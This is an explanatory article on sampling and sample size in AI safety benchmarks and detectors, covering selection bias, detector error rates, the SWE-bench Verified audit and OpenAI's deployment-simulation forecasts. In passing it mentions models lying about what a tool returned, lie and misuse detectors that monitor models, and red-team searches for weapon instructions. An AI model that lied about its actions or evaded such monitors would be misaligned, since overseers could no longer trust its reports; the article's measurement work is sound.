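# Representative sampling and sample size in tests of AI safety detectors and benchmarks

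## What does a score on a test set estimate?

Researchers and developers judge AI systems largely by running them on test sets. A test set is a finite collection of items, such as exam questions, coding tasks or harmful requests, with a rule for scoring the responses. A benchmark is a test set on which many groups report scores. Some benchmarks measure capability, or what a system can do, while safety evaluations measure whether it does things it should not, such as helping with a crime. Researchers also use test sets to check detectors, which score an input or output for lying, attack or misuse. A detector can be a classifier, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) or a judge model.

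People usually want a test score to estimate how a system will perform on inputs that nobody tested. A test may contain 200 questions or attacks, but customers will ask other questions and attackers will try other attacks. Whether the score supports any conclusion about those inputs depends on how the test items were chosen and how many there are.

### Two readings of 80%

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right and its developer reports 80%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that this figure could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on exactly these 200 items. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of items like them. The best simple estimate of both is 80%,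 but the two estimates have different uncertainty.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same item and scores 80% on a 200-item test, it will score 80% on every rerun, so its benchmark accuracy is 80% with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because the model might have scored 77% or 84% on a different 200 items of the same sort. Rerunning the test can't show whether the original items happen to be easy.

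Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which adds another source of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, splits the score on each item into the model's average success rate on that item and the luck of the single answer. The variance of the whole score then has two parts:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance) / n

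Between-item variance is the spread of success rates across items. Within-item variance is the average spread of repeated answers to the same item. Only within-item variance adds uncertainty to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed. An estimate of generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the items are a random sample, so between-item variance adds uncertainty too.

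Suppose the model always solves half the items of this kind and solves each item in the other half six times in ten, for an average of 80%. The between-item variance is then 0.04 and the within-item variance 0.12. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is the square root of the variance of the score. With 200 items, it is about 2.4 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.8 for generalized accuracy. If the model answers every item hundreds of times and the tester averages the results, the error in benchmark accuracy falls towards zero, but the error in generalized accuracy never gets below 1.4 points because the extra answers add no new items.

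For items with only a right or a wrong outcome, the two parts always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the true share of right answers. That gives the textbook formula:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 74.5% to 85.5%. Over repeated samples, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

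This formula belongs to generalized accuracy. As NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, points out, an evaluator who attaches it to benchmark accuracy gets an interval that is too wide. Keller and colleagues ran 22 language models on three benchmarks, among them GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Some pairs of models there may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. "Model A beats model B on GPQA-Diamond" can therefore be well supported while "model A is better at questions of this kind" is not. (Mixed models, a regression technique, narrow the interval for generalized accuracy at the price of further assumptions.)

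Tasks with the same average score can also differ in their mix of the two variances. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. On word problems about small tables, NIST reports that the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On the other task, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more. A tester with money for more runs would gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated answers on the logic task.

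Safety tests have within-item error too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 20 times on each safety prompt, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is). A single run agreed with the majority verdict of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts. The overall refusal rate from a single run may be off by much less than 7.5 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a list of which prompts the model refuses is much less reliable.

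### Where the population comes from

"Items like these" is a vague description of the population, which is the full set of inputs, tasks or conversations about which someone makes a claim. Statisticians have worked with two kinds of population for about a century, as *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) recounts. One is a finite set of real persons or things. The other is an infinite, imagined set, which the statistician "Student" wrote in 1908 "need not actually exist". Miller's super-population of questions is imagined, since nobody has a list of all possible graduate-level chemistry questions from which a benchmark's makers could draw theirs.

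The population can be more concrete for a deployed system. If a company wants to know how often its customer assistant will give dangerous advice next year, the population is every conversation the assistant will hold that year. The company cannot sample conversations that haven't happened, but it can sample last month's logs. The logs are its sampling frame, the list or procedure from which items can be drawn. If a computer picks 200 logged conversations at random, with equal chances, the result is a probability sample. The chances don't have to be equal, but every item in the frame must have a known chance above zero of being selected, so that the analyst can correct for any differences.

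An engineer might instead read through the logs and keep the 200 most worrying conversations. This is a hand-picked sample, in which someone uses judgement to choose items that are hard, typical or interesting. Or the company might take 200 conversations that a colleague had already exported for another purpose, which is a convenience sample. In both samples the selection chances are unknown, and both are prone to selection bias, a systematic error that arises when the chance of selection is related to the outcome. The engineer picked conversations that looked likely to go wrong, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate in the logs.

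Even a perfect random draw from the logs leaves the step from last month to next year. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), a paper on choosing which items to label, writes the error as a sum:

estimate − truth = (estimate − average over the finite pool) + (average over the finite pool − truth)

Random selection and a large n limit the gap between the sample and the pool. Statistical methods can estimate the remaining gap, between the pool and the wider population, only if the pool is itself a random sample of that population. If new users arrive or attackers change their methods, no formula based on last month's logs can measure the resulting difference.

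Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical analysis of what benchmark scores can support, give three conditions that together justify the step from a score to expected performance:

- the test data are independent of the model, so that, for instance, the developer did not train on them;
- the items are independent draws from one distribution;
- there are enough of them.

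They call these conditions sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, a random sample from an underlying population can replace the independent draws. A reader can easily check the number of items but, as they say, nobody can directly test the condition on the draws. It is a guideline for collecting the data, and later analysis of the scores can't show whether the collectors followed it.

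Most safety evaluations do not begin by defining a population to sample from. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) says that staff at the major laboratories usually curate a set of adversarial prompts, score the responses for harmfulness and compare the result with earlier models or a threshold. The paper argues that such evaluations are informative and that the useful question is which claims they establish.

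### More items shrink only one kind of error

Let p be the true value in the population and m the value that a selection procedure would give on average if someone repeated it many times. The difference m − p is the bias. The error of any single score is its distance from m plus the distance from m to p. Square that sum and average it over repetitions, and the cross term vanishes, because the scores lie evenly around m. What remains is:

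mean squared error = bias² + variance

Only the variance has n in its denominator. Suppose a model would get 70% right in the population, but the test makers' way of picking items favours easy ones, so the model scores 80% on average. The table compares the root mean squared error of that procedure with that of a random sample.

| Items | Typical error, hand-picked (10-point bias) | Typical error, random sample |
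|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.4 points | 10.2 points |
| 200 | 10.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 10.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 20,000 | 10.0 points | 0.3 points |

However many items the test makers add, their estimate is no more accurate than one from a random sample of 21 items. Statisticians would call 21 the effective sample size, the number of independent random draws that would give the same precision. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the error from hand-picking. With 20,000 hand-picked items, it runs from 79.4% to 80.6%, a narrow range ten points from the true value.

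A bias of ten points is not far-fetched. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give figures from which one can work out an example. They set the refusal rates of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, on the safety benchmark AIR 2024 beside the frequency of four kinds of request in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to a chatbot. The model refused 65.3% of test prompts for sexual content, 68.2% of those on violence and extremism, 84.4% on self-harm and 86.0% on hate. With equal weight for each category, it failed to refuse 24% of the time. Sexual content is by far the most common of the four in WildChat, however, and with weights that follow WildChat the failure rate becomes 34%. The model's responses are the same in both calculations. (WildChat has sampling biases of its own, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so 34%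 is not the truth either.)

The bias can be hard to see even when the makers of a test try to avoid it. ImageNet, an influential image classification benchmark, has roughly 100 test images in each of 1,000 classes, so the standard error of an overall score is below 0.2 percentage points. In a 2019 experiment that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking held. The gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which is evidence against blaming years of tuning to the original test set. The experimenters attributed the gap to subtle differences in how the images were collected. Neither set is a probability sample of the world's images, so nobody can tell which of the two scores is the biased one.

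### Scores for detectors

A detector can go wrong in two ways, by missing a bad case or by flagging a harmless one, and a single percentage blurs them together. Suppose a tester runs a lie detector on 200 transcripts, of which 50 contain a lie:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad case | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless case | 15 | 135 | 150 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 15 of 150, or 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on bad cases (80%) and on harmless cases (90%), which is 85%. Each rate has its own sample size. The true positive rate is calculated from the 50 bad transcripts, not all 200, so its standard error is 5.7 percentage points.

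These figures depend on a threshold, since most detectors produce a score and someone decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest transcripts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest transcript, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

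None of these measures depends on prevalence, the share of the population that is a bad case, so a tester can fill a quarter of the test set with lies even when lies are rare. But the share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on prevalence. In the table above, 40 of 55 alarms are genuine. If the same detector ran on production traffic, the real conversations between users and a deployed model, and one conversation in 1,000 were bad, then among 100,000 conversations it would catch 80 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Plain accuracy would also be misleading, because a detector that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time on this traffic, with a balanced accuracy of 50%.

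The sampling problem applies separately to the lies and the harmless transcripts. A true positive rate of 80% describes lies like the 50 in the test. If the tester wrote clumsy lies, or chose harmless transcripts that look nothing like a lie, both rates and the AUROC will overstate the detector's performance.

### How benchmark makers choose their items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Many benchmarks combined several ways of choosing items, so the shares overlap:

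| Way of choosing items | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a task space and pick items within it strategically | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take data that are readily available | 27.0% (see below) | 12.3% |
| Random: define a task space and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for convenience sampling. Its recommendations say that 27.0% of benchmarks used it, but its results say that 12.3% used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would total 39.3%. The recommendations also describe the 17.1% as random or stratified sampling (stratified means drawing separately within subgroups). Random selection is the rarest of the four practices with either figure for convenience sampling.

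Even 17.1% probably overstates the share of benchmarks that represent a population of interest, because a random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a test built from them would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers, where language models do poorly. The review's percentages are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

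As for random error, only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in a paper that first appeared in January 2026. They did not record how the benchmarks' makers drew their items, so the review has no comparable count of sampling methods. They found that 89% of the benchmarks test on fixed, predefined data and 81% cover only risks that are already well understood. These findings are consistent with hand-picking but do not prove it, since a fixed set could be a random draw.

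Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the 210 benchmarks acknowledge some source of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Benchmark makers who do something about it mostly check whether human or automated graders agree with each other. Yu and colleagues describe point estimates without confidence intervals as typical, although they give no count, and some benchmarks do report intervals. The omission is odd, because 79% of the benchmarks use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, and the basic standard error of a proportion takes one line of arithmetic. AIR 2024, for example, reports its refusal rates without intervals. A language model wrote most of its prompts, with human review, so an interval would describe refusals of prompts like those, not of the requests that users send.

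## How does picking test items by hand distort a score or a ranking?

Even a weak relation between how test items are chosen and the outcome can greatly bias a score. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for this bias. Meng had election polls and government records in mind, but the formula applies to any average over part of a finite population, including a model's failure rate on a set of prompts.

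### Meng's identity

Give every prompt in the population two numbers. G is 1 if the model fails on the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the prompt is in the test set and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate in the test set is then the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is f, the share of the population that the tester picked. Subtracting the true failure rate (the population average of G) leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so:

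measured rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between selection and outcome over the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a true failure rate p. The formula holds however the tester picked the prompts, but it requires the recorded outcomes to be correct, so a grader's mistakes are a separate source of error.

Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 prompts and its model fails on 5% of them. An engineer picks 10,000 by hand, a fraction f = 0.01 of the total, and the correlation between a prompt being picked and the model failing on it is 0.05. The error is this correlation times √((1 − f)/f), which is 9.95, times the standard deviation of failure, which is 0.218. That comes to about 11 percentage points, so the engineer reports a failure rate of 16%. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would typically be off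 by 0.2 points. A random sample of only four prompts would typically be off by about 11.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but here it means that the engineer was 3.6 times as likely to pick a prompt on which the model fails as one on which it doesn't (3.2% of the failing prompts went into the test set, against 0.9% of the others). Anyone looking for trouble could easily manage that. The ratio of the two chances, r, gives another way to write the same result:

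measured failure rate = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

This version includes neither the population size nor the test set size. If the engineer had preferred easy prompts, making failing prompts half as likely to be picked as passing ones, the measured rate would have been 2.6%.

Meng draws a more dramatic conclusion, called the "law of large populations". For a fixed correlation, the error of a non-random sample, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population size. The algebra is right, but the same correlation describes different selection behaviour in populations of different sizes. If the engineer's 10,000 prompts came from 100 million instead of one million, a correlation of 0.05 would be impossible, because even a test set of only failures would reach just 0.044. Meng warns that such limits exist. For prompts, judging how strongly a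 tester favours failures is probably easier than guessing a correlation.

Meng estimates from survey data on the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and saying so was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Meng could estimate the correlation only because the election revealed the true vote. The sample alone isn't enough, because R is 1 for everyone in it and it has no information about the people outside it. A developer with a hand-picked test set can't estimate the correlation either until someone draws a random sample from the logs.

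### When the order of two detectors flips

Picking test items by hand often biases the scores of systems with different strengths by different amounts, which can put the worse system ahead. A bias that affected every system equally would matter less, because it would not change the ranking. Suppose two detectors look for misuse, some of it blatant and some subtle. The table shows the share of cases each detector catches.

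| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant cases | 95% | 80% |
| Subtle cases | 40% | 70% |
| Test set, 80% blatant | 84% | 78% |
| Population, 30% blatant | 56.5% | 73% |

A tester who collects mostly blatant cases will recommend detector A, although B would catch far more of the misuse that actually occurs. Collecting more cases with the same mix would not correct this. With 10,000 cases, A's six-point lead would be about eleven standard errors. The ranking of real lie detectors has also changed from one test set to another.

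The two detectors score the same when two-thirds of the cases are blatant, because B's advantage on subtle cases (30 points) is twice A's advantage on blatant ones (15 points). If A were better on both kinds, it would lead on every mix of them. Meng's identity gives the same condition when the outcome is A's result minus B's result on each case. The error in the measured lead then depends on the correlation between selection and that difference. A test set that is too easy for both detectors by the same amount inflates both scores but doesn't change the lead. Something like this may explain why all the models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet but kept their ranking.

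Testers can guard against a reversal by reporting results for blatant and subtle cases separately, so that readers can weight them by the mix they expect. But this helps only with differences the tester thought to separate, and the cases within each kind still need to be typical of that kind.

### Keeping the items that one model fails

Test makers who want a hard benchmark often run an existing model on a pool of candidate items and discard the ones it solves. The model in the earlier example averages 80% because it always solves half the items and solves each of the others 60% of the time. If the makers run it once and keep only the items it fails, it will average 60% when they run it on those items again. Its score is below 80% because every remaining item comes from the harder half, and above zero because the first failures were partly due to chance.

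Now suppose a second model also averages 80% with the same pattern, but the items it struggles with are unrelated to those the first model struggles with. It will score 80% on the filtered set. A leaderboard would show the second model 20 points ahead, although the two are equally good on the full pool. Real models tend to struggle with many of the same items, so the gap would usually be smaller, but the model used to filter the items is still at a disadvantage.

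Filtering by failure can also distort what people conclude about a benchmark itself. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems, each based on a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model's solution counts if it passes software tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

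- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the solution. One problem required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In an OpenAI audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, engineers judged 59.4% to be broken. OpenAI picked those problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so broken problems are probably much more common in that group than among the other 362, and the 59.4% rate should not be generalized to the whole benchmark. If the engineers judged them correctly, at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are broken.

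The true share could be higher. An audit of problems that models fail is also likely to miss the opposite fault, tests so lax that they accept wrong solutions, because models would appear to solve those problems. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. The problems that models fail are still the right ones to examine for that question.

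### Dropping ambiguous items

Test makers also tend to remove items whose right answer is unclear, because a wrong answer key makes a score unreliable. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and kept 500. But real bug reports are often vague, and programmers have to work out what the writer meant. A score on the cleaned set is therefore a weaker measure of how well a model handles the reports that programmers actually receive.

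Removing ambiguous transcripts from a test can inflate a detector's score. If a detector is right on 95% of clear transcripts and 60% of ambiguous ones, and 30% of transcripts are ambiguous, its overall accuracy is 84.5%. A tester who drops the ambiguous ones will report 95%. That figure is accurate for clear transcripts, and some of the ambiguous ones may have no agreed right answer. But readers may mistake it for the accuracy on all transcripts, so testers should at least report how many transcripts they removed.

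Test makers sometimes drop items for reasons unrelated to quality. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, SafetyBench's makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords and kept 300 in each of seven categories, so that the test would get past the content filters and rate limits of commercial models. Removing the most sensitive questions may well change the result, in a direction that is hard to predict. Using the same number of questions in each category also distorts the result if users don't ask about the seven subjects equally often.

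### Collecting past incidents

Test cases drawn from past incidents can also be unrepresentative, even though nobody made them up, because an incident enters the record only if someone notices and reports it. Suppose 1,000 conversations involve misuse, 300 of them blatant and 700 subtle. Staff notice 56% of the blatant cases and 6% of the subtle ones, and they record every case they notice. The incident file will then hold 168 blatant and 42 subtle cases. That makes it 80% blatant, although the population is 30% blatant, and 80% is the same mix that put detector A ahead of detector B.

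The distortion is worse if an existing detector supplies the incidents. If every case was included because detector A flagged it, A will catch 100% of them on a rerun, assuming it gives the same output each time. Another detector can at best tie with A, even if it would catch many cases that A has always missed.

Taking test items from public records causes a further problem, because AI developers train on those records. SWE-bench's problems come from public code projects, and the original fixes are public too. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and found that each could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It also found signs that models do better on problems they saw in training. Because the problems were public, they were convenient for the benchmark's makers to select and easier for the models to solve,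 so the selection is related to the outcome. A company that wants to use a model on private code should expect a lower score than the benchmark gives.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

Studies of medical diagnostic tests can have the same fault, now known as spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that studies can misrepresent a test if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

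Most diseases are a matter of degree and every test has some error, so people close to the borderline are the easiest to misclassify. A study that compares very ill patients with very healthy volunteers includes few of these people, which can make the test look more accurate than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, which would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community. Women at the clinic are mostly either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, while the community includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

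Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated how large the effect could be, using an imaginary test for bacterial infection. When researchers try the test on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, its true positive rate is 97% and its false positive rate is 3%. In the general population, those rates are 72% and 8%. If one person in ten is infected, a doctor who relied on the clinic study would think a positive result was right 78% of the time, when the real figure would be 50%. These numbers depend on assumptions chosen for the simulation, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its usual size.

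Epidemiologists measured the size of this distortion in 1999 by comparing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. Case-control evaluations, which recruit people with the disease and a control group separately, gave ratios 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as evaluations that used an ordinary clinical population. A detector that catches 80% of bad cases and flags 10% of harmless ones has an odds ratio of 36. If that ratio tripled and the false positive rate stayed at 10%, the detector would seem to catch 92% of bad cases.

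When another team repeated the exercise on 487 other studies, the ratios were 4.9 times as high in studies of severe cases and healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the interval was 0.6 to 37. The evidence was firmer for studies that looked back at existing records, whose ratios were 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2). This is some reason for caution about test sets built from old incidents. Selection can also make a test look worse than it is. Ratios were about half as high in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that chose patients by their symptoms.

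*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* also found consistent evidence that case-control designs affect the results, and that biases of various kinds generally affected the true positive rate more than the false positive rate. The medical figures can't be assumed to hold for AI detectors, where the cases and errors are different. But a tester who compares lies written to order with ordinary customer chats is running a case-control study. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that such studies often select people whose true condition is more clear-cut than in practice, which has the same effect as dropping ambiguous transcripts.

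The usual case-control study is biased because its cases and controls come from different places and nobody knows how likely each person was to be included, not because it has extra bad cases. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* simulated studies that drew both cases and controls from one defined group of patients whom doctors suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. The accuracy estimates, averaged over 100 simulations, were close to those from the full group. A tester who finds all the lies in one set of logs and draws honest transcripts at random from the same logs avoids the problem with the usual design.

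### How far benchmark prompts are from real ones

If hand-picked prompts differ from what users type, the difference should be visible in the text. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. The paper measured similarity both by counting shared words, with more weight on rare ones, and by using a small neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together.

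| Similarity measure | Among benchmark prompts | Between benchmark prompts and real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Meaning | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts are thus three to three and a half times as similar to one another as they are to real queries. This is unsurprising, since every benchmark prompt asks for something harmful, while most people ask chatbots for help with everyday things. The figures would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity of real queries to one another, which may also be low because people ask about so many subjects.

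The paper also measured distances between whole collections. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, about as far as each was from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the distances, which suggest that the benchmarks differ from each other about as much as from ordinary conversation.

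The author cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so comparing the benchmarks with it doesn't show how far they are from real attacks. A set of attack prompts could be far from ordinary conversation but close to what attackers send, as its makers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic. She knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

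In Meng's identity, selection biases a score only through its correlation with failure, not through differences in wording between test prompts and real queries. Prompts that closely resemble real queries could therefore give the wrong failure rate, while very different prompts could give the right one by luck. Without an assumption linking the benchmark prompts to real queries, finding no failures on the benchmark puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

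### Why testers still pick by hand

A tester looking for failures wants selection to correlate with failure as strongly as possible. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon in one conversation in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing at least one such case. An expert who knows which questions are dangerous and which phrasings have fooled earlier models might find the failure in an afternoon.

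One confirmed failure also proves, without a sampling frame, that the failure is possible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses the strength of this evidence as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the testing procedure reports a failure from a model that isn't capable of it. If ε is 5% and the procedure always succeeds against a capable model, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20. If the procedure succeeds half the time, the factor is 10. For a developer deciding whether to fix something before release, this may be enough evidence.

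Like testers who pick items by hand, attackers don't choose their inputs at random. They try things until something works, then may reuse it and share it with others. A skilled tester who searches as attackers do may find a new attack before it appears in any logs, though testers and attackers can have quite different ideas about what to try.

The number of failures found can't show how common failures are. Fifty confirmed failures could come from a model that fails once in 100 conversations or from one that fails once in ten million. Hard prompts might still help predict failures after release, and OpenAI has compared them with a sample of real conversations to find out whether they do. Comparing counts between models is just as risky. If one team finds 50 failures in its model and another finds 30 in a rival model, the second model may be safer, or the second team may have had less time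 to look.

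## Does a sample of real conversations predict failures better than selected hard prompts?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether real conversations or selected hard prompts better predicted how often three models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave after release. Their method, deployment simulation, replays users' conversations with the previous model, lets the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. It predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour better than the hard prompts did, but its estimates of how common each kind of misbehaviour would be were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

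### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random, with equal chances, from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
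4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and freeze it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers sample individual messages, so a long conversation is more likely to be selected than a short one. This suits a forecast of bad replies per 100,000 replies. The part of the conversation that they keep, called the prefix, still contains the old model's earlier replies, so the new model writes one reply in a conversation that might have gone differently if it had written the earlier ones too. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

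The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine cover the model's own conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. The researchers forecast the behaviour of each model after GPT-5 from conversations with the previous model, which gave three forecasts. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, and made only the GPT-5.4 forecast without having seen the outcome.

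### What the hard prompts measure

OpenAI's hard prompts, which it calls Challenging Prompts, also come from real users. They are messages that led earlier models to misbehave, and OpenAI reports results on them in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. They should resemble real use more than invented prompts do, so they are a fairly strong baseline for the simulation. They cover nine categories of disallowed content but none of the categories about the model's conduct.

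The failure rates of GPT-5.4 show how much the choice of prompts matters:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed on the violence prompts two and a half times as often as on the sexual ones, but in real use, failures with sexual content were eight times as common as failures with violent content. One reason is that the first column covers only prompts chosen for each category, while the second covers replies of every kind, so its rates also depend on how often users raise each subject.

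Nobody would read 16.9% as a forecast for real use. To get one, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, using the results of the three earlier models:

log(real failure rate) = a × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + b

Three points are very few for estimating the two unknowns a and b. The simulation's failure rate is already a forecast, so it needs no such conversion.

### Which way will a failure rate move?

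A developer deciding on a release may mostly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. In 13 of 27 cases (nine shared categories for each of three releases), the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of 1.5× or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller changes | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

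The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes, where the two methods disagreed in five cases and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, one or the other would be right in all five one time in 16. The evidence is weaker than that because the cases are not independent: the same categories recur, and each middle model's rate counts in two changes.

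Three of the five disagreements concern extremism, where none of the four models failed any Challenging Prompt. Williams and colleagues count a tie as a wrong prediction. That seems fair, because a test that every model passes gives no warning. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Accounts of this result have tended to omit or obscure these small numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report, gives the result as 92% against 54% without mentioning that there were 13 cases. A forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the same percentages as findings of the GPT-5.4 study, although only four of the 13 cases come from that release and the other nine are retrospective.

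### How common will it be?

The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves look good at first. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5×. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across the 60 category-release pairs, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

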